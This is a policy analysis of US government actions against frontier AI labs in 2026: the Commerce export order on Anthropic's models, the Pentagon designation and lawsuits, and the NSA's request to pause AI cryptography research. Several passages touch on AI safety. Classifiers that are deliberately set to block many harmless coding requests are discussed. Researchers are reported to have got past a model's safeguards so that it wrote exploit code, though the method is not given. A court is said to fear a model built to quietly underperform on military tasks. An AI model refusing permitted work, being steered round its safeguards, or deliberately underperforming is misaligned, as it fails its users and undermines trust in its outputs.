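Neither can show what executives believe, and some people with much less to gain held the same view. *The three main doctrines* quotes an account of background conversations with President Biden's senior officials, who repeatedly raised China and were blunter about it in private than in public. The argument is also older than the Trump administration's request for comments. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) identified "AI nationalism" as one of the recurring ideas in the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024. At the hearing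 where Altman proposed licences, IBM's Christina Montgomery wanted rules only for specific uses of AI, to avoid hindering innovation.

### Telling sincere claims from convenient ones

A motive is a reason to check an argument, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. Anthropic gains if China gets fewer chips, but anyone can see that a smuggler could split a large order into small ones. Nvidia gains from selling to China, but it may be right that Huawei will grow faster without American competition. An American official might distrust Abiri because he teaches at Peking University, but where he works doesn't affect the size of the gap between American and Chinese models.

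A company's motives matter more when outsiders can't check its claims. An official could reasonably give less weight to Lehane's warning about fair use and Anthropic's forecast of when powerful AI will arrive than to the same claims from someone with no commercial stake in them.

The best evidence of sincerity is probably a company acting alone in a way that puts it at a disadvantage. The waiting period that Amodei proposed for every lab would delay Anthropic, but it would also help keep the companies in their present order, with Anthropic near the front. The 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted by itself is much shorter, but it gives rivals a small advantage, so it is better evidence of what the company believes. The ban on Chinese-owned customers is similar evidence.

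Consistency is weaker evidence that a company's position is independent of its commercial interests if those interests haven't changed. Amodei opposed chip sales to China in 2025 and again in 2026, when the government was allowing more of them, but Anthropic was a chip buyer throughout. It would be stronger evidence if a lab started selling chips abroad and still wanted strict controls.

It would also help to know whether the companies ask for the same things in private as in public. Draft bills and leaked messages occasionally show this. Lobbying reports could show it every quarter if Congress required companies to state which side they took on each bill.

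## What happened when the government restricted or punished a lab?

In 2026 the US government twice invoked national security against a frontier lab, both times Anthropic. In June the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny foreigners access to its two newest models. Anthropic obeyed within hours, objected in public and negotiated, and the department lifted the order after 18 days. In a dispute with the Pentagon over the military uses of Claude, Anthropic instead refused the government's terms, and it sued in two courts when the Pentagon labelled it a security risk.

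The Pentagon dispute is about who controls how the military uses a model. Nobody ordered Anthropic to keep anything secret, so the case is only indirect evidence about secrecy. It shows when a lab will defy the government and the consequences it then faces. The June order is closer to state-imposed secrecy because it limited who could use a model, although Anthropic remained free to write about the models.

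### A limit Anthropic chose

Anthropic had already restricted one of its own models. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to use its hacking skills for defence. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before letting outsiders use the model, and later gave government partners access too, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

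At the time, Anthropic thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Two months later it thought it had better ones, and on 9 June it released a new model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests as well. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

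A lab that restricts its own model keeps control of decisions it would lose under a government order. Anthropic chose the partners, some of them foreign, and judged when its safeguards were good enough for a wider release. The restriction probably lost Anthropic some sales, but publicly calling a model too powerful to release is also good advertising for the next model.

### The order of 12 June

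Three days after the launch, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg (2026) quotes him as requiring a licence for any export of the Mythos or Fable models to any destination or any "foreign person", wherever that person was. This included Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

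Lutnick did not describe the danger, but Anthropic later explained it in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Officials had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor. The researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and all eight models it tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If these tests are right, foreigners could get from Kimi everything that Amazon's technique offered them.

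The government had a better argument than the Amazon report alone suggests, but it was an argument for withdrawing Fable 5 from everybody, and Lutnick's letter did not restrict Americans. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from a tool that, by Anthropic's account, is better at hacking than all but the most skilled people. An official who saw those safeguards fail in a small way three days after launch could reasonably want to stop and check. However, an American criminal can use a way around the safeguards as easily as a foreign one.

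Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it supported the government having the power to block a model, and it did not dispute that the order was legal, but it objected to the evidence and the procedure. It argued that a narrow weakness did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to every lab would stop nearly all new frontier models. It wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It mentioned its foreign employees but made no separate complaint about the order's breadth.

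### When access counts as an export

When a company shares controlled technology or source code with a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, on the theory that people can take home what they learn. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". If a French engineer on a work visa opens the weights of a controlled model in San Francisco, the lab has probably exported them to France. The rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States.

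Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets it inform a company that a particular item needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. Commerce has often sent chip companies similar "is informed" letters about specific buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called this letter's breadth unprecedented, because it covered every foreigner in the world.

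Chatting with a model probably does not count as receiving its technology, because the user gets answers but never sees the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce Department wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release. Mayer Brown adds that the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate remote access. The bill would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

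The government's best reply is that access may eventually give away part of the technology through distillation, a risk Anthropic itself had often warned about. But under the rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a finished computer program does not count as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out its source code. *Harvard Law Review* argues that the mere possibility of distillation should not count as a release either.

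The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a narrower theory: a single answer from a model could count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to make a controlled item. That could justify blocking such answers, but Lutnick had restricted the models themselves.

Even if access counts as an export, a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence is a strange basis for cutting off Canadians. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The government lifted the order a week later, so the courts may never settle the question. Anthropic does not seem to have sued over the order.

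### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for approved American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. He also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos had fewer safeguards but came back first, presumably because officials knew who would be using it. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

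Anthropic had made concessions. It had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but that also blocked more harmless coding requests. It also promised to:

- give selected agencies earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards;
- quickly tell officials about serious ways around the safeguards;
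- show the government its reports on misuse before publishing them;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research.

Anthropic's promise to show officials its reports on misuse resembles prepublication review but is milder, because Anthropic did not offer to wait for their permission. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reported that Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. But some of those commitments continued earlier cooperation, so it is hard to tell how much the order achieved.

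Anthropic also lost some control over who could use Mythos 5. In April it had chosen its Glasswing partners itself. At the end of June, although the legal restriction had ended, it wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on giving more of them access.

Also on 26 June, another developer, which Mayer Brown does not name, released its new models first to a small group of partners because officials had asked it to. It had told the government which partners were taking part. It called this a short-term step and expected a wider release within weeks.

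Amazon, Microsoft and Google agreed to work with Anthropic on a common way to judge techniques that get around safeguards. In Anthropic's draft, a technique would score higher if it gave users more ability than existing tools, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use and was easy to find. Officials could use this scale to decide when to act, though the companies would write the standard for judging their own products.

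House members were uneasy about the procedure and wrote to the Commerce Department on 18 June to ask about what they called a "significant new application" of export powers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

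### What the Pentagon wanted

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

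In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address and might therefore allow, so a promise to obey the law did not satisfy him.

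The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. So the two sides were mostly arguing about who should decide on such uses. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, did not want a supplier to have a veto over military operations. This argument has some merit, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's board. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, added that the military faces uncertainty if an important supplier reserves control over lawful uses. But a buyer that dislikes the terms can choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch.

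On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on the 27th to accept. If it didn't, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other, because the first treats Claude as a danger to the country and the second treats it as essential.

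Amodei refused publicly on the 26th, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for those that relied on it. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban would have stopped Amazon, which sells cloud services to the Pentagon, from renting computers to Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

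Government lawyers later interpreted the ban more narrowly. They told the California court that military contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, as the law firm Wiley reported in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

### Two courts, opposite answers

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in California and one in Washington. It argued that the government had punished it for its views, skipped the required procedure and gone beyond what the laws allowed, but it did not claim a right to the Pentagon's business.

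In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything on 27 August. The law in that case concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system. Lin found that once the military has installed Claude, Anthropic cannot see how the military uses it, change it or switch it off. Government lawyers had conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's remaining argument was that officials did not trust Anthropic, largely because it had criticised them in the press. Lin wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", and held that punishing the company for its criticism violated the First Amendment.

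She also relied on what officials had done. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei draft contract language and wrote that they were "very close here". According to news reports in April, the National Security Agency and NASA were beginning to use Mythos. These actions are good evidence that officials did not see Anthropic as a saboteur, though an agency can distrust a supplier and still need its product for a while.

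The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed. In April it refused to suspend the second designation, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design so that it would not perform some military tasks. That finding concerns what Anthropic could do before delivery, whereas much of Lin's reasoning concerned what it could do afterwards. The Pentagon tests each new model before use, but tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations.

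This fear, however, applies to any closed model. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude a "fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The same is true of models from OpenAI and Google. Anthropic differed mainly because it had said openly which uses it opposed. If saying so makes a company a security risk, other labs have a reason to keep quiet about their limits. The third judge, Karen Henderson, called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing and later dissented.

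The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems for now. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Since 2018 the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases.

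### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, which shows how little pressure one lab can apply when a rival is ready to take its place. Hegseth had made the same point at the February meeting, when he said he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Amodei, who was not a neutral judge, dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked.

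A group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, but only in a personal capacity. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists about a dozen briefs from March, and neither company filed one in its own name. Four technology trade associations, including TechNet (2026), supported Anthropic in a brief. A company can defend a principle through its trade association without openly confronting an important customer, but the associations' support doesn't show that OpenAI or Google asked for the brief.

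### Why Anthropic sued only once

Anthropic could satisfy Lutnick's June order with a technical fix and closer cooperation, and it was willing to offer both. The order applied "until further notice", and his department was soon discussing how to end it. The Pentagon, by contrast, wanted Anthropic to give up limits that the company called part of "the very purpose for which our company was founded". The Pentagon's designation was permanent, and Anthropic told the Washington court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

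Suing in June might have been as quick as negotiating. Judge Lin suspended the Pentagon's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, about as long as the June order lasted. But the court in Washington had refused to do the same, so a lawsuit in June might not have won a suspension. Suing would also have been a little awkward for a company that had just asked Congress to let the government block unsafe models.

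Just Security reported that some observers suspected Commerce had singled Anthropic out because of its quarrel with the Pentagon. The other developer's limited release on 26 June is some evidence against this, since it suggests that officials were worried about powerful models in general. But Anthropic got an order with 90 minutes' notice, rather than a request like the one the other developer received.

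The government normally keeps "is informed" letters confidential. Anthropic announced this one the same evening and could hardly have hidden it, because both models had become unavailable to every customer. If officials had restricted a model before its release, the public might not have noticed.

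## What happened when the NSA asked labs to pause cryptography research?

In the autumn of 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) asked frontier labs to stop using AI to look for weaknesses in encryption. The NSA breaks foreign codes and helps protect the American government's communications. No lab announced the request, which became public only when The New York Times reported it on 3 December. The request is the clearest known case of the government trying to restrict a lab's research rather than who can use a finished model.

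### How AI could weaken encryption

When a customer connects to a bank's website, the two computers have to agree on a secret key even though someone may be listening. They usually do this with public-key cryptography, which depends on mathematical problems that are easy to create and extremely hard to solve. RSA, one of the oldest systems, depends on the difficulty of factoring. Anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody has published a practical way to recover them from their product. Elliptic-curve cryptography depends on a different problem that is also easy to create and hard to solve.

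A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems, but nobody has built one. To prepare, the standards agency NIST has issued standards for post-quantum cryptography, which relies on problems that should be hard for quantum computers too. Many of these problems involve lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point closest to a given position is very hard because there are so many directions to search.

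Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. Cryptographers trust them mainly because many clever people have tried to solve them and failed. An AI system better at mathematics than those people might find a shortcut that works on ordinary computers, and then an attacker would not have to wait for a quantum computer.

### The private warnings and the request

Anthropic was still publishing this kind of work in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented two attacks that the company's researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for signing messages. The other was a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Neither attack affected any system in use.

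Other results were more worrying. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking privately with the NSA and CAISI since the summer. The labs told the agencies that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

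According to the New York Times account, as summarized in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA then asked the two labs to halt their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. The request left room for some research to continue, but the NSA wanted far fewer people to work on it and wanted to know what they were doing.

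In mid-November Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told the company's researchers to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* and Faisal's summary of the Times story. Faisal (2026) adds in *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'* that Chen reportedly warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet" and wanted any such work to be strictly "need-to-know". It isn't clear whether Chen was passing on the NSA's request or would have given the instruction anyway. OpenAI's own systems depend on encryption, so it had good reasons to be careful with a way to break it.

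### The published papers and the withheld findings

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography. The main result was a quantum algorithm for attacking certain structured lattices, the kind used in NIST's main post-quantum standards. Two days later the NSA issued an urgent warning about encryption. According to Faisal, the Financial Times reported that unpublished work by OpenAI and Anthropic had caused the warning. Despite the timing, the lattice papers did not cause it, and both companies later confirmed that the unpublished work was unrelated to those papers.

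| | Lattice papers | Withheld findings |
|---|---|---|
| Who made them | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| What they affect | Some post-quantum cryptography | Some of the cryptography that protects the internet today |
| What an attacker would need | A quantum computer far beyond any that exists | Not public |
| Who knows the details | Anyone who reads the papers | The two labs, the US government and probably a few others |

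The withheld findings probably concern RSA, elliptic curves or both. In a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed and that it was "a big deal". He advised people to assume the problem affected anything that used either system. But two people familiar with the findings told the Financial Times that they did not compromise RSA-2048, the version that protects most websites and online banking. Both statements could be true if the labs had found a method that weakens RSA without making it practical to break 2048-bit keys.

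Anthropic's decisions about what to publish look fairly consistent. It published its attacks on HAWK, lattices and shortened AES, which threatened nothing in current use, and withheld the one attack that did. A careful lab could have made the same choices without government pressure.

### The first week of December

In an advisory on 2 December, the NSA told operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. It also wanted them to become better at replacing one algorithm with another, ahead of a 1 January deadline in its existing timetable (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The NSA said that AI companies had disclosed recent discoveries affecting some systems in use, and that these and quantum computers together posed "a significant threat". But in a separate statement the same day, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA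 and the White House cyber office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

Eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Microsoft, backed the call for an upgrade. British officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery and also saw no immediate danger. Investors still sold bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, and its price fell below $52,000. When officials warn about a secret discovery but give few details, people may imagine something worse than the truth, but giving more details would help hostile researchers work out where to look.

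OpenAI and Anthropic tried to ease concerns on 5 December with a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). They wrote that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses had always existed, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when".

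They also said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They were adding safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

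The White House promoted this statement alongside one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who also leads the administration's task force on superintelligence. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes Clayton as writing that the labs had to act responsibly, as they had promised in the White House accord. The accord gave the government no role in checking the labs, but Clayton now cited it to support cooperation with the intelligence agencies.

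### Did the labs stop?

In their statement, OpenAI and Anthropic neither announced nor denied a pause. VandeHei reported on 6 December that the administration had asked for one, but that it was unclear whether every lab had agreed. But two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request, in a report carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). According to the report, Google had practically stopped its work in November, and one of the sources said Anthropic's pause began in October.

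The evidence is strongest for OpenAI, because The Information saw Chen's internal message. The evidence for Anthropic comes from sources cited by both The New York Times and Reuters, while the evidence for Google comes only from the Reuters report. Google did not respond to a request for comment.

The accounts may conflict less than they seem to. In their statement, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote in the present tense that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release. A lab could stop searching for new attacks but keep running such tests, perhaps with the small team that the NSA wanted, and people could disagree about whether that counts as a pause. Anthropic also published its lattice papers about two months after its pause reportedly began, so the pause excluded either finished work or lattices.

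Outsiders will find it hard to settle this, partly because the companies are keeping the dates of their discoveries secret. If a lab announced another weakness in January, nobody outside could tell whether it had found the weakness before or during the pause.

### The rules the NSA is considering

According to Reuters, the NSA has shown the companies a draft of stricter rules. Under these rules:

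- people in the AI industry would need a US security clearance for sensitive cryptography work;
- AI companies would have to limit how well commercial users can find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms;
- the NSA would get a first look at any significant finding in AI-assisted code-breaking.

Reuters could not find out whether the rules would be compulsory, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

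The clearance requirement would change the labs most. In 2025 the labs had asked for clearances so that their staff could receive government secrets and do government work. Now employees would need one to study mathematics on their own company's computers. Reuters notes that the government has rarely required clearances for theoretical science. Labs would have to seek exemptions for their foreign experts or take them off the work. One of the sources said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work after the government classified it.

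OpenAI and Anthropic have already started working on limits for commercial users. But someone designing a new cipher has to attack it to test it, and so asks a model much the same questions as a criminal would. If the safeguards are strict, honest cryptographers will get many refusals.

The first look resembles prepublication review, but Reuters does not report whether the NSA could forbid publication. The NSA also has a conflict of interest. If it learns of a weakness before anyone else, it can use that weakness to read foreign messages, and may then prefer that nobody fixes it. The December advisory is evidence against the worst version of this worry, because the NSA urged everyone to stop using the vulnerable systems, and did so sooner than the companies had expected. But the labs had begun to report their progress months earlier, and the public can't know what the agency did with the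 information before the advisory.

### Reviews of unreleased models

The NSA's influence may extend beyond cryptography. VandeHei reported that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays them. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back" several models, and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

If he is right, the government already has some of the power over releases that Anthropic wants Congress to create, but without the published rules Anthropic also wants. Anthropic objected publicly to the Commerce Department's order in June, but none of the labs seems to have objected publicly to the NSA's reviews.

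This evidence is thin, though, because VandeHei did not name a model, a company or a source, or explain what "rejected" means. Trump's June 2026 order made federal reviews voluntary, so a rejection might be anything from an official expressing concern to a threat of export controls. A lab may also have agreed with the reviewers and held a model back willingly.

### Would a pause make encryption safer?

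Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, thinks the government should not slow this research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) distinguishes between being careful about disclosure and slowing discovery. She favours coordination between labs, security agencies and cryptographers, and thinks people may need time to fix a system before anyone publishes an attack on it. But cryptographers trust a system because it has survived many attempts to break it, so with fewer attempts they would know less about which systems are safe. She also doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but most academic cryptographers would probably say much the same.

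The cryptographer Matthew Green thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at attacking cryptography, because the world is replacing its public-key systems. He said so in a July comment that Willison (2026) posted. A flaw in a new standard is much easier to deal with if it is found before billions of devices use the standard. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

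The case for restriction depends on timing. If a lab finds a practical attack on RSA, the world can't replace the old cryptography in a week, because it is built into browsers, bank systems, cars and satellites. Even OpenAI and Anthropic, which know what they found, need until 2027 to upgrade. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. An upgrade protects only future messages, so a successful attack would permanently expose those already collected.

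Theft is another risk. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China might steal the labs' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. An attack on encryption would be much easier to steal than a model, because it might fit into a few pages. Pausing the research would reduce this risk, because spies can't steal an attack that hasn't been discovered.

Soghoian's objection is good against a permanent ban but weaker against a short pause. Even without a monopoly on the mathematics, the NSA can get what it needs if other countries find the weaknesses later than they otherwise would and the rest of the world uses that time to upgrade. The time gained depends on how far behind the Chinese labs are. One of the Reuters sources mentioned estimates that they were only 90 days behind, and said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. On those figures, Chinese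 labs could soon be ahead in cryptography research, though not in AI generally, since the other research continued.

The two sides may be arguing about different research. Looking for more attacks on RSA and elliptic curves does little for defenders, who already know they should replace both, but looking for attacks on the post-quantum standards is much more useful because everybody is about to depend on them. A pause that covered only the older systems would meet most of the NSA's concerns and many of Goldwasser's. The division would be imperfect, because a new mathematical idea may work against both old and new systems, and a model that gets better at attacking one kind will probably get better at attacking the other.

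The NSA is still doing this kind of research itself. According to Faisal's summary, The New York Times reported that the agency had spent recent months using AI to test cryptographic standards and was guarding the results closely. So the pause partly moves the research from the labs to the government, where fewer people can check it.

### The dispute of the late 1970s

The NSA had a similar conflict with university researchers half a century ago. Until the 1970s, governments did most of the serious work on cryptography, and they did it in secret. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, and a year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT invented RSA.

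In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the engineers' association IEEE, which was about to hold a conference on information theory. He warned that presenting cryptography papers to foreigners might violate the arms-export rules. The NSA said he had acted on his own. Because of the letter, MIT held back copies of the RSA paper while its lawyers looked into the question. Hellman presented his students' papers for them because Stanford's lawyers thought a tenured professor would be easier to defend.

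The next year the government used a stronger tool, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets it order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret if publication would harm national security. In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received such an order for an encryption device. He faced up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he discussed the device. Davida and his university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within about two months. It also withdrew a similar order against a group of Seattle inventors who had designed a voice scrambler.

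Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then tried negotiation. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a study group of academics and government representatives, and in 1981 the group recommended voluntary prepublication review. Authors could send papers to the NSA, which could ask for changes but not require them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought restraints were unnecessary and would damage research. Some researchers sent in papers, the NSA seldom asked for changes, and public cryptography kept growing. The government tried again in the 1990s to control strong encryption, mostly through export rules, and largely failed.

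This history makes the NSA's judgement look poor, since RSA went on to protect much of the world's trade. But the comparison is only partly fair, because the government has a better argument this time. The academics of the 1970s were mostly inventing stronger encryption, and the NSA worried that it could no longer break it. The labs in 2026 have found ways to break encryption that everybody uses. Publishing a new cipher helps people protect themselves at once, whereas publishing an attack helps criminals until everyone has upgraded.

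The NSA also had an easier task in 2026 than in the 1970s, when it had to persuade researchers at many universities, who needed little more than pencils and modest computers. This time it had to ask only the few American companies whose models and computing power made the work possible.

But the Invention Secrecy Act would be of little use to the NSA now. The act works through patent applications, and a company that has found a flaw in somebody else's encryption has little reason to file one. The agency would need another legal basis or the labs' consent.

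The academics debated the 1981 arrangement publicly and knew they could refuse to take part. In 2026, the NSA sent its proposals privately to the companies, and the cryptographers whose work the proposals would affect learned about them from the press.

### How willing were the labs?

OpenAI and Anthropic took their findings to the government, agreed to keep their methods secret and let officials help decide what the public would hear. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, strongly supported government control of this kind of research, though it would restrict his company. On a podcast broadcast on 6 December, he called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said that who sees what, and when, is "the kind of decision that the government correctly has decided they get to make".

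Anthropic has not gone as far in public. In the joint statement, the two companies also pushed back somewhat, citing Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The Reuters sources said AI researchers and cryptographers were frustrated. The labs therefore seem quite willing to keep a dangerous result secret, but less happy to stop looking for new ones.

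It is hard to tell how free the labs' choice was. The NSA reportedly made a request, but a lab that refused could expect an order like the one Anthropic had received in June. There is no public record of a lab refusing, but a refusal might have stayed secret.

The labs had their own reasons to agree to the pause. Their model weights, customer data and payments all depend on encryption, and no company wants to be responsible for breaking the encryption that the internet relies on. The pause also cost them little money, because none of them sells attacks on encryption. Altman called encryption something of a "special case", in which the government has an unusually strong interest. The proposed clearance rule would be harder for the labs to accept, because they might have to take cryptography work away from some of their best cryptographers.

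## Would the labs accept wider secrecy, including over automated AI research?

OpenAI and Anthropic would probably accept secrecy about particular dangerous findings, and short release delays while officials test a model. Google would probably accept the delays too, but it has said much less about the rest. Meta would resist almost anything that keeps a finished model from the public. None of the four has asked for a secret national project.

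The table gives estimates of how each company would respond if the government made a measure compulsory for the company's most advanced work. "Likely" means that the company has already asked for or accepted something similar.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearances for a small team | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Clearances for all frontier researchers | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
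| Secret research methods | Likely | Likely | Possible | Unlikely |
| Prepublication review | Likely in a few dangerous fields | Likely in a few dangerous fields | Possible | Unlikely |
| Delayed release | Likely | Likely | Likely, up to about a month | Unlikely |
| Forbidden release | Possible | Likely, under a clear law | Possible | Unlikely |
| Government ownership or a single national project | Small stake likely, control unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely, unless international | Very unlikely |

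### Clearances and research methods

OpenAI and Anthropic asked for faster security clearances in 2025, so they would probably not object to having a small team cleared. In June 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations mentioned reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the NSA to work on offensive cyber operations. Google wants its proposed regulator to have some cleared staff, and Mark Zuckerberg has offered to lend Meta's engineers to the government.

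Requiring security clearances for every frontier researcher would be far more disruptive, because the labs would have to move most of their foreign researchers to less important work or lose them. Google was already asking in 2025 for it to be made easier to recruit foreign experts. The NSA's draft rule for cryptography is the closest thing to a test, and no lab has publicly accepted it.

The labs already keep many research methods secret. Dario Amodei explained why in CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an interview shortly after the March 2025 submissions. He said some algorithmic secrets worth $100 million were "a few lines of code", and that people were surely trying to steal them and might be succeeding.

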